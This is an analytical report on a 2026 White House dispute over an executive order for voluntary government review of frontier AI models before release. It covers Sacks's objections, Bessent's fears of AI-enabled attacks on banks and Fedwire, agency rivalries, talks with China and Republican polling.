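Sacks preferred to spread power out. According to Shortform, he wanted people to be able to run AI models themselves and favoured strong antitrust measures if a few companies came to dominate the market. Worrying about concentrated power makes sense for someone who expects his political opponents to return to office. An official who can decide that a model is too dangerous because of its hacking ability could, with a broader mandate, decide that it is too dangerous because of what it tells people about elections or medicine.

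The usual reply, correctly, is that an executive order does not bind later presidents. A future president could order compulsory reviews whether or not Trump had signed anything, and would still need legal authority that no executive order can create. But Trump's disclaimer would not bind a successor either, and the May draft would have made compulsory reviews much easier to introduce by leaving behind a working system, including a classified test, trained staff and companies used to handing over their models.

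Cancelling the order carried a similar risk. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that if a serious AI-based attack comes and the government has no orderly process, the White House will improvise one under immense political pressure, and they expect it to overreach. Congress would probably be willing to give the president the missing authority. Sacks was right that the draft would have made a future licensing system easier to build, but leaving the government unprepared could have made one more likely. His argument that testing for hacking could lead to control of speech is less convincing. The draft's test measured cyber abilities. A president would have needed a different test and a different legal argument to police models' political output, and the courts would examine that argument under the First Amendment.

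### Whether companies were already doing enough

Sacks's last argument to Trump was that companies were already cooperating. He could point to the CAISI agreements, Anthropic's limits on Mythos, and OpenAI, which according to Kahn had released GPT-5.5 only to partners in a "trusted access" programme.

This fits awkwardly with his other objections. If companies were already giving the government early access, a voluntary order covering the same access should not have slowed them much. Sacks could reply that informal cooperation is flexible, since a company can agree to two weeks for one model and none for the next, while a published 90-day window sets an expectation. That is reasonable, but it is again an argument for a shorter window.

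Under the informal arrangements, the government also treated similar companies differently. Kahn reports that it examined the expansion of OpenAI's programme less closely than Anthropic's, although GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has called this kind of back-channel access "opaque and essentially lawless", a phrase that Frazier and Rozenshtein quote. Ball and Frazier had a stake in the idea of an early-access period, having earlier proposed a similar one, but the criticism ought to trouble Sacks especially, because someone who fears officials using informal power over AI companies has good reason to want the rules written down.

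This was the weakest of his five arguments. Cooperation in May depended on the goodwill of a few companies, one of which was suing the government. It set no common threshold and included no regular way to get models to hospitals and utilities.

### Who agreed with him

Baasch is Sacks's only ally inside the administration named in the reports. Semafor does not say how many accelerationists were at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, or what they told Trump. Neither office was united, given Hassett's comparison with drug approval and Vance's warnings to the AI companies in April.

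Parts of Sacks's case had wider support than his opposition to the May draft. On 2 June the White House science office, which Kratsios ran, objected on X to a New York Times report about the new order. It said the government was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, says that government should partner with innovators and not stifle them. Kratsios had worked on the order and Wiles had revived it, so people on both sides of the May dispute accepted that a general licensing system would be a mistake, but they disagreed about whether the May draft was a step towards one.

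### Sacks's business interests

Critics have suggested that Sacks was protecting his firm's investments in AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of holdings in companies with links to AI while working in the White House. Sacks rejected the article's accusations, and his spokeswoman said he had complied with the ethics rules for special government employees.

The May draft would have affected those holdings mostly indirectly. Only a few companies train frontier models, but many start-ups build products on them, and investors in those start-ups benefit when new models arrive quickly. They would suffer if an AI-led attack scared customers away, so the order's effect on a broad AI portfolio is hard to predict. Sacks was not simply speaking for the biggest developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the order.

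His other positions don't settle the question of motive. Fortune reported that in June he warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, but both a principled opponent of state power and an investor would do that. According to Shortform, Sacks has accused Anthropic of promoting safety rules that would hamper its competitors. If a commercial motive is enough reason to dismiss his arguments, Anthropic's could be dismissed on the same grounds.

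Sacks's interests are more relevant to how he argued against the order than to whether he was right. He made his case in a private call on 21 May, and officials who might have questioned his claims, or offered Trump a shorter window as a compromise, learned of the call too late. When Trump's aides met on 1 June to settle the shorter version, Sacks joined by phone, and Wiles and Bessent were there to answer him.

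## Bessent and Wiles's case for the order, and the fear for the banks

Bessent agreed with Sacks that the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI, and often said so publicly. He backed the May draft anyway because he feared that attackers would use the newest models against the banks. Wiles also backed it, but she has said very little publicly about her reasons.

### How an attack could spread between banks

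Every bank runs software with undiscovered flaws, and banks have been protected partly because finding and exploiting a flaw took skilled people a long time. Michael Hsu, who headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, from 2021 to 2025, told a conference in late May that Mythos would make it "very, very easy" for criminals to attack, according to Stanford's *Experts explore AI’s financial impact beyond the soundbites* (2026).

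Repairs are harder to speed up. AI can help write a patch, but a bank still has to test it before installing it, because a patch that breaks the system recording customers' deposits could do as much damage as an attack. Suppose AI tools uncover 50 serious flaws a month in a bank's systems and its engineers can safely fix 20. After six months the bank has 180 open flaws, and an attacker may need only one of them.

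The danger grows when banks share suppliers. Many small banks rent the program that keeps their customers' accounts from one of a few specialist companies, and banks of all sizes rent computing power from the same large cloud providers. An attacker who broke into one supplier could disable many banks at once, including some with excellent defences. The security company CrowdStrike accidentally gave an idea of the scale in July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of its customers needed days to recover.

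The payment rails are the most widely shared systems. If they stopped working, even a bank that had not been attacked could not pay other banks.

AI-assisted fraud, in which a criminal uses a cloned voice or a convincing message to trick one customer, is a separate danger from attacks on financial infrastructure. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* covers both and describes the attacks as the bigger danger. A government review of new models would do little about fraud, because criminals can already commit it with older ones.

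### What an outage of Fedwire would do

Fedwire is the Federal Reserve's system for large, immediate payments. Each bank that uses it has an account at the Fed, and a transfer lowers one bank's balance and raises another's. In the first three months of 2026, Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, according to figures Mueller cites. That is about $4.6 trillion per business day, so the transfers over seven business days roughly equal the annual output of the US economy.

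Suppose the Fed discovers an intruder one morning in the computers that run Fedwire. It shuts the service down because it can no longer be sure the balances are right. A couple buying a house that day can't complete the purchase because their bank can't send the money to the seller's bank. A manufacturer misses a payment to a supplier. Most people notice nothing at first because their cards still work. Card payments run on other networks, and the banks settle up with each other later.

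By the afternoon some banks are short of money they can use. Banks rely on incoming payments to cover outgoing ones, so even a solvent bank that expects to receive $2 billion and has promised to pay out $1.9 billion is in trouble if the $2 billion never arrives. Normally it would borrow from another bank overnight, but that loan would also travel over Fedwire. Mueller reports that a handful of private alternatives exist but could not handle all the transactions. CHIPS, the largest private system for large payments in dollars, could not fully replace Fedwire because its members use Fedwire to pay money in and take it out. The Treasury also moves its own funds over Fedwire, so the government would have trouble making payments too.

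If the outage lasted into a second or third day, companies still waiting for money would start to delay wages and bills. Customers would hear about it and might try to withdraw their savings. Randal Quarles, a former Fed vice chair, told the Stanford conference that modern communications helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank almost overnight in 2023 by spreading panic faster than in any earlier American bank run. Depositors could not wire their money elsewhere while Fedwire was down, so they would probably withdraw cash first, and the larger run might come on the day the service resumed. The Fed would need to convince people that its records were correct before it restarted the service.

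The payment system can survive a short outage. In February 2021 an error by Fed staff took Fedwire and several other payment services offline for a few hours. The Fed kept the system open later than usual that day, and no panic followed. But the Fed knew the cause was an accident. After an attack, it would have to find out whether the intruder had altered records and still had access, which could take much longer. The fear of an attack is therefore reasonable.

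None of the examples that Anthropic published in April specifically involved a financial institution, though one browser flaw could have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

### What worried Bessent

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on people familiar with the meeting. Bessent and Powell arranged it at short notice at the Treasury's headquarters, which was easier because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Regulators class all the banks involved as systemically important, meaning that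 the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system.

Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The Fed is independent of the White House and employs examiners who know how banks operate. The Bank of Canada also met the country's main banks that Friday to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning its own meeting. Since other officials shared Bessent's alarm, Anthropic's marketing is unlikely to explain all of it.

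The officials told the banks to take Mythos seriously and to use it to look for holes in their own defences, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. Only banks with access to the model could do that, and Anthropic decided who got it. JPMorgan was already a launch partner. Semafor reported that the Treasury was seeking access the following week so that it could look for vulnerabilities. The Treasury was therefore asking a private company for a tool it thought the banks needed urgently, while the Pentagon was treating the same company as a supply chain risk. This may have given Bessent reason to want a more regular arrangement.

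People familiar with the talks told Mueller that Bessent took a more active role in AI policy after financial institutions said that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Fed's payment rails. The banks had worried about the rails long before Mythos, and had worked with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money during an outage. They had also warned that the growing number of nonbank companies with access to the rails could add to the risk. AI made the problem more urgent, but the lack of a good substitute for Fedwire would have remained a weakness even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

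Bessent was blunter in public about the risk to banks than officials usually are. When a Fox News interviewer asked him on 3 May whether Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he replied, "You should." The warnings that reportedly moved him were about the banking system as a whole rather than individual accounts. In the same interview he called Mythos a "step change" and predicted that other companies would soon match it. If several such models were coming within months, the government had a stronger reason to set up a standing process than if Mythos were the only one.

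Cai and colleagues reported that Bessent was privately alarmed by the slow pace of AI policy even before Trump called off the signing.

### Why early access might help, and why it was voluntary

Under the May draft, trusted partners would have received a powerful model before the public, giving them time to find and fix flaws in their systems. If a company releases a model to everyone at once, banks and attackers start searching for flaws on the same day, and the banks are at a disadvantage because they still have to make and test repairs.

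Suppose 500 small banks rent account software from one supplier, and the software has a flaw. If the supplier were a trusted partner, it could find the flaw and write one patch for all 500 banks before criminals could use the same model to look for it. Shared suppliers can spread repairs as well as attacks, so the choice of partners mattered at least as much as the length of the review window. Giving early access only to the biggest banks would have left out the small ones and the software companies they depend on. Frazier and Rozenshtein also worried that organisations outside the chosen group might be less prepared for new threats.

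Bessent's public remarks mostly passed over the limits of early access. Early access gives defenders time, but some repairs take longer than 90 days. It does not cover models that are stolen, released by foreign laboratories or made by companies that stay out. It also does not create an alternative to Fedwire. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reported that by October the largest American banks were preparing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe as well as trying to prevent one. That is sensible, because no review would catch everything.

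Bessent kept describing the problem as a trade-off, which may explain why he preferred voluntary terms despite how frightened he seems to have been. He spoke of a "very important calculus" between safety and innovation on 3 May and a "very difficult calculus" in late June, and both times he stressed keeping America's lead. He was consistent enough that this was probably his real view and not just something he said to reassure Trump.

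He also had practical reasons to prefer voluntary terms. Only Congress could have given the Treasury a general power to make companies hand over their models, and legislation would have taken at least months. The government also needed help from the companies' engineers, who understood the models far better than any official. The largest developers were already cooperating, so a voluntary order could start with most of the important companies.

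At a Senate hearing on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the shorter version, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told Bessent that an entirely voluntary regime "will put our banking system at risk". He said he had seen a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent answered that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

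Bessent also told Warner that the only change from the previous draft was a tighter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, cut from 90 days to 30. But the leaked May draft already gave the Treasury 30 days to create it. The review window was cut from 90 days to 30, so Bessent may have confused the two figures, or he may have been thinking of another draft. Either way, his answer made the June order sound stricter than the version Trump had refused to sign, when the main change had loosened it. Warner's description doesn't fit the leaked text either, since the review and the clearinghouse in that text were both voluntary. He may have seen an earlier version.

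A voluntary review works well with developers that already worry about misuse. Warner's objection is strongest for the company least likely to cooperate, because a single company that skips the review could release a model that puts every bank at risk. Bessent's best reply would have been that the banks needed help that summer, and no compulsory scheme existed or could be set up soon.

### The talks with China

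An American review could not stop criminals from using a Chinese model. If Chinese developers soon matched Mythos, as American officials expected, banks would face the same danger from models that the Treasury could not see early. Bessent already led economic talks with Beijing, so he was well placed to raise the problem there.

On 14 May, during Trump's summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations were planning a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". Bessent told CNBC that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. On this view, America's lead gave him bargaining power and so another reason to want a review that did not slow American companies down much.

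An order would have been useful before such talks. American negotiators could hardly ask China to control access to its strongest models if their own government had no process for doing so. They also needed to know which American agency would be responsible. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the June order, observes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that China has a similar problem. A test with an agreed threshold and a named department in charge of it would have given the two sides something specific to discuss.

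There is only indirect evidence that the Treasury itself pressed for a signing before the talks. Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) reported on 8 May that the administration was considering executive action just as AI might join the agenda for Beijing. Five days later, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) blamed the delay on disagreement among officials and "a time crunch" with the summit. Both reports connect the order with the trip, which is consistent with the Treasury wanting the order first, but also with the White House being too busy with the summit to finish it.

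The summit came a week before the planned signing, and the talks went ahead without an order. The June order was in place by 20 September, when Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The mechanism could help the banks if it gave early warning that a dangerous model had leaked, but each government would have to be willing to admit that it had lost control of one.

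In November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is a real diplomatic result, but it does not protect a payment system from criminals.

### What is known about Wiles's reasons

Bessent gave interviews and testified to Congress, but there is little evidence of Wiles's views beyond her post on X in May and what anonymous colleagues told reporters. Axios reported that she was receptive to Bessent's concerns, which suggests that she accepted his argument about the banks, but not that she had reached it herself or held it as strongly.

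Wiles's job may explain some of what she did more simply. A chief of staff wants one agreed policy, whatever its content, and reviving the order after 21 May would have restored both Bessent's plan and her authority over the process.

Wiles was also a political strategist, and midterm elections were approaching in November. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says polls showed that Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even at some cost to innovation. A voluntary order would have let Republicans avoid angering the industry while still saying they had acted. This motive is plausible, but nobody has quoted her giving it.

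These differences affect how much Wiles's support strengthens Bessent's case. If she relied on his judgement about the banks, they made only one independent assessment of the danger between them. Her backing shows that the president's most senior aide had come to accept the plan, which mattered a great deal to its chances of being signed but is little evidence of whether Fedwire was at risk.

### Whether the Treasury should lead

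Among people who wanted the government to act, the strongest objection to Bessent's plan was that he had put his own department in charge of finding and fixing software flaws. CSIS points out that much of the government's technical expertise in cybersecurity is in the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director's office, all of which the June order gave only consulting roles on the clearinghouse. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI-related threats, but gave the lead to Homeland Security. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that helps organisations find flaws in their software, wrote that the clearinghouse "mirrors" that proposal.

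Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, on 3 June why CISA was not in charge. Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI came from people seeking "financial gain", and that he was comfortable with Bessent leading because the two departments were working together. His first point is a good reason to involve the Treasury closely but a weaker one for putting it in charge, since criminals also attack hospitals for money, and a hostile government might attack the power grid for other reasons. Mullin was also unlikely to criticise a colleague's new role in front of Congress.

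Bessent's supporters had a better argument, which was that companies trusted him. A voluntary clearinghouse depends on organisations reporting their own weaknesses, and they will not do that for an official they distrust, even if the staff are experts. Axios reported that Amazon went to Bessent when it had safety concerns about Anthropic. He had also brought AI executives and bank leaders together. He told the Senate that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them.

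The Treasury was already the federal agency responsible for working with the financial sector on cybersecurity, and its secretary chairs the council of regulators that watches for threats to financial stability. Between March and May, it held four roundtables on AI, which covered cybersecurity and financial stability among other subjects. This prepared it to help banks, but it had much less experience with water plants or rural hospitals, which the clearinghouse was also meant to serve.

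Trust in Bessent may not extend to his whole department. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so a bank that reports a serious flaw could worry about how its supervisor will use the information. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported in July that after the clearinghouse took shape under the name Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity lawyer warned banks that reporting a vulnerability could expose them to regulators or lawsuits. Putting CISA in charge would have eased the worry about regulators, because CISA does not supervise banks, but banks would still have had to consider lawsuits.

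## The other officials and allies who wanted a say

A week after Trump called off the signing, Politico reported that his aides had split into three camps over AI. Sacks wanted light regulation so that American companies could stay ahead of China. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, wanted "greater barriers" around models like Mythos. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* quotes that phrase from Politico's story.

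Two senior White House officials described the camps, and at least one of them was defending the May draft. In remarks reprinted in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, this official said the review was not mandatory but the companies had all agreed to abide by it. That may be an overstatement, because Musk, who runs xAI, said he did not know what the order contained. Wiles and Bessent had backed a specific plan for weeks, so The Daily Beast's description of them as "on the fence" is misleading. One official thought Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

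By late July, many of the people involved in the dispute over the May draft were also arguing about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They lined up differently on this issue, and in more than three camps. "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides," a senior White House official told WIRED. Bessent, a moderate in May, took perhaps the most aggressive position on Chinese AI and threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions. Cairncross also took a hard line, although he and Bessent had been quarrelling for months.

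The drafting process may have added to the friction. According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarises Politico, Cairncross's office consulted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. The May draft did not go through the inter-agency process, in which departments normally comment on an order before it reaches the president. Several departments still negotiated over the wording, as Kahn reported, but officials outside those talks had no routine way to ask for changes.

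### Hegseth and Michael

One of the officials who spoke to Politico called Hegseth and Michael "AI hawks" who feared someone could exploit the technology for "nefarious purposes" and wanted to keep it from China.

There is a good argument for their position. Testing a model does not stop anyone from stealing it, and a Chinese intelligence service with a stolen copy of Mythos could use it against American networks however carefully the NSA had measured its abilities. A voluntary first look also does not stop Chinese laboratories from distilling an American model, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Stronger security at the AI companies and limits on who may use a model would do more to prevent both. But strict limits would also keep the model from hospitals and banks that need it for defence, and would cost the companies the revenue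 that Sacks wanted to protect.

Reports differ on how hard the two men pushed. A second White House official told Politico that Hegseth thought the order did not go far enough. *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reported that the Pentagon played a secondary role in the drafting and that Michael was more interested in getting the military early access to frontier models. Both accounts could be right, since Hegseth could have thought the draft too weak without trying hard to change it. His department also had less need to fight for a role, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and its director would have decided which models were covered.

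Hegseth wanted tighter controls on AI while he was punishing Anthropic for restricting what the military could do with its models. These positions were compatible, because the controls he wanted would have applied to other people, and in both cases he wanted the government rather than a company to decide.

### The quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross

Bessent complained that Cairncross was not moving quickly enough to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system from Mythos. Cai and colleagues cited four people, including a senior American official, as sources for the complaint. They also reported that the two men disagreed about "their respective lanes".

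Some of the known dates support Bessent. He met the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, while Cairncross's office began working with the major AI companies only at the end of April, according to TechCentral.ie. One official told Politico that the government had known about the model since February. But Cairncross had joined Vance's call with AI executives in April, and an order was ready for Trump to sign about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, which is quick for an order that gave work to so many agencies.

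Sources told Axios in June that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved. The White House had put him in charge of responding to Mythos, but Bessent then held his own meetings with AI executives and secured the clearinghouse for the Treasury. If an attack had succeeded, Cairncross might have taken the blame for a response he only partly controlled.

The dispute worsened in June, when the administration clashed with Anthropic again. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was planning to leave, which would leave the office with less technical expertise. Cairncross had no technical expertise in AI, according to WIRED, but current and former staff credited him with taking the hard security problems seriously. In July the magazine still described his role in policy on Chinese AI as outsized, so he had not lost his influence to Bessent.

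He left in November, which does not settle who was right. Axios reported that he wanted to give Trump time to confirm a successor before Democrats would take over the Senate in January. Matishak added that Stephen Miller had reportedly pushed for him to go, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Bessent had complained about his speed. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

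### Lutnick and the Commerce Department

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick already had early access to new models through his department's testing office, CAISI. Two people told WIRED that this was one reason he played a minimal role in the executive order despite his interest in it.

It cannot be the whole explanation, because the May draft would have reduced CAISI's influence. According to a Washington Post story that Kahn cites, Commerce wanted to keep its lead in evaluating models, and the intelligence agencies were trying to take over. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to the industry, and reports that CAISI's announcements about testing disappeared from NIST's website. So Commerce fought over the testing even if Lutnick stayed out of the drafting. Commerce had experience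 testing models, and the intelligence agencies had the classified knowledge.

Lutnick's own views are less clear. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, reports that he wanted the federal government to stay out of the way. WIRED put him in the middle because he had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. The controls restored his standing in the White House, where officials had complained about his television interviews and his weak grasp of his department's jurisdiction. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. He may have cared more about keeping AI policy at Commerce than about how strict it was.

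He and Bessent were also old rivals. Both had lobbied for about two weeks to become Treasury secretary before Trump chose Bessent. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) reported in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* that the two fought in November over Chinese companies' access to advanced Nvidia chips. Bessent wanted tougher limits and complained publicly that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce then published a rule stating that it was written "by and at" the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Cairncross's complaint that the Treasury had become too involved looks more plausible after this episode, although the dispute was about chips and not models.

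### The G20 meeting in September

Commerce also competed with Kratsios's White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The rivalry became visible at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where American officials were recommending light regulation to other countries. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers". The remark was partly fair, because Commerce controls exports and tests models, while Kratsios's office mainly advises.

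Kratsios organised Tuesday's programme, where Musk, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared by video. Lutnick hosted Wednesday's talks, with guests including Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and told Axios that he had invited people "only in person". One source said Musk would have travelled to the meeting if the two offices had coordinated better, but another said Musk's team had always wanted video.

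The offices also disagreed about what to discuss. Data centres had become a difficult issue for the midterm elections, and officials had planned to avoid the subject, partly because Chinese representatives were in the audience. Kratsios raised it with Musk anyway, according to a source. These arguments were mostly about status and organisation, so they are poor evidence of a disagreement over whether the government should review frontier models. But they suggest that officials were still competing to speak for the administration on AI three months after the June order.

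### Vance's position

Vance shared some views with both sides. His warning to AI executives in April was close to Bessent's argument, but by September, according to Raw Story, he was publicly questioning why AI companies had suddenly started asking for rules. Sacks had voiced the same suspicion about Anthropic.

This would have made Vance a natural go-between for Sacks and Wiles, but the reporting does not show him carrying offers between them. It describes opponents of the May draft trying to reach Trump through Vance's staff. Vance's fear of attacks on local hospitals was a reason to favor signing the draft, but his distrust of the biggest AI companies could be a reason to reject a process they had helped to shape.

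### The White House's public denials

The White House publicly denied any split. Its spokesperson Liz Huston said after the cancelled signing that Trump's team was "united in executing his bold agenda". In June she told Axios that the team, "including Secretary Bessent and Sean Cairncross", was working closely together. Kratsios told reporters at the G20 meeting, "We're one team", and a spokesperson called the story about the meeting "fake news".

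These statements deserve some weight, because the officials who described the infighting were anonymous and often wanted to damage a rival. But Huston made a general claim about unity and did not dispute that Sacks had called Trump or that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow. Trump was more open in November, when he told reporters that his advisers had "two different views" on chips and that neither was wrong.

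### The letter from Trump's allies

Some of Trump's supporters outside the government wanted much stricter rules than the May draft. On 18 May, three days before the planned signing, Axios published details of a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies. The signatories included Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First, the conservative group that organised the letter. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Kahn noted that many religious Christians are suspicious of AI and see it as a kind of "false god".

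The signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They compared AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Aircraft makers cannot sell a new airliner until regulators certify it, so the comparison implies the licensing system that Sacks feared. Signing the May draft would not have satisfied these allies, because it included a disclaimer against such a system.

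They had few open supporters in the White House. Axios reported that Sacks and Wiles had both pushed back earlier that month when Hassett compared the plan with drug approval. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

The letter also had signatories from outside Trump's base. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists among the signatories Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Conservatives were already arguing about AI before Mythos appeared. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* traces the clear division among them to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

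### What Republican voters told pollsters

Morning Consult conducted the poll most directly about the dispute for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy. It surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May, with a margin of error of four points. The table shortens the poll's wording, which the nonprofit's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives in full.

| Question | Answers |
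|---|---|
| Do you support a plan President Trump is considering for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release? | Strongly support 47%, somewhat support 30%, somewhat oppose 8%, strongly oppose 5%, not sure 11% |
| On oversight of "Big Tech companies", is your view closer to Sacks ("We’ve got to let the private sector cook") or Bessent ("We’re going to make sure that things stay safe")? | Bessent 71%, Sacks 12%, not sure 17% |
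| Which approach to testing do you prefer? | Independent testing required by law 71%, companies voluntarily testing their own systems 17%, no testing standards 12% |
| Should the government be able to delay a release if national security experts find a serious cyber or biological threat? | Yes 81%, no 8%, not sure 10% |

The seemingly decisive poll result on Sacks and Bessent is weak evidence of what people thought of the order, because the pollsters set a slogan about cooking against a promise of safety, and few people will choose against safety. The pollsters also left out part of Bessent's position. In the same remarks, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026), he said that AI companies should be able to "continue to innovate".

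The question about approaches to testing offered a choice between companies testing themselves and a legal requirement. It left out the May draft's approach, in which the government would have tested models that companies chose to submit. Naming Trump in the first question probably also raised support among Republicans. According to Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, the sponsor had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing, so it was not neutral.

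Other groups with an interest in the result found similar majorities. The Future of Life Institute reported that 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reported that 88% of voters favoured evaluating AI systems for national security. Both organisations had staff who signed the Humans First letter.

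Pollsters without that stake asked broader questions and also found that most Republicans wanted more regulation. A Democratic and a Republican firm surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News on 15–18 May, and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Of those, 65%, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

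Voters' opinions on the specific choice in the May draft are less clear. In June the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters of all parties about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, according to *The AI Safety Majority*. It was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, the closest of the eight to what Trump had refused to sign. The same voters preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). This is awkward for Sacks, but also for Bessent and Wiles, whose plan was voluntary.

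None of these figures measures how many Republicans would change their vote because of AI, and Trump did not act as if many would. On 14 September, seven weeks before the midterms, he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

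## The order Trump signed on 2 June, compared with the May draft

The June order has the same title and five sections as the May draft, and almost the same wording. The administration made only two substantive changes. It cut the review window from 90 days to 30, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted about the review.

### Twelve days of bargaining

Senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework for AI indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration much the same thing, because their models would only become more powerful. AI companies had also complained that 90 days was too long, so Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross knew which part of the draft to change.

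Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June that he had been in San Francisco on Saturday 30 May to see the AI laboratories, according to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Finance Committee Hearing*. He was already in California for a speech at the Reagan Library the day before, and he did not tell the senators what he and the companies had discussed. But Trump approved the order two days after the meeting because he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and the meeting was an obvious chance to find out whether it would.

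Trump worked out a compromise at a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, according to *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) in the Washington Post. Bessent, Cairncross and Hegseth attended, as did Wiles, according to WIRED's sources, and Sacks joined by phone. Few of them were likely to side with Sacks, since Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles had worked to revive the order and Hegseth reportedly thought the May draft was too weak. Sacks still did well on the window, which the administration cut from 90 days in the May draft to 30, when some in the industry had asked for 14.

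A source told Axios that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. Both terms were already in the leaked May draft, so Sacks did not add them, though he may have had to defend them.

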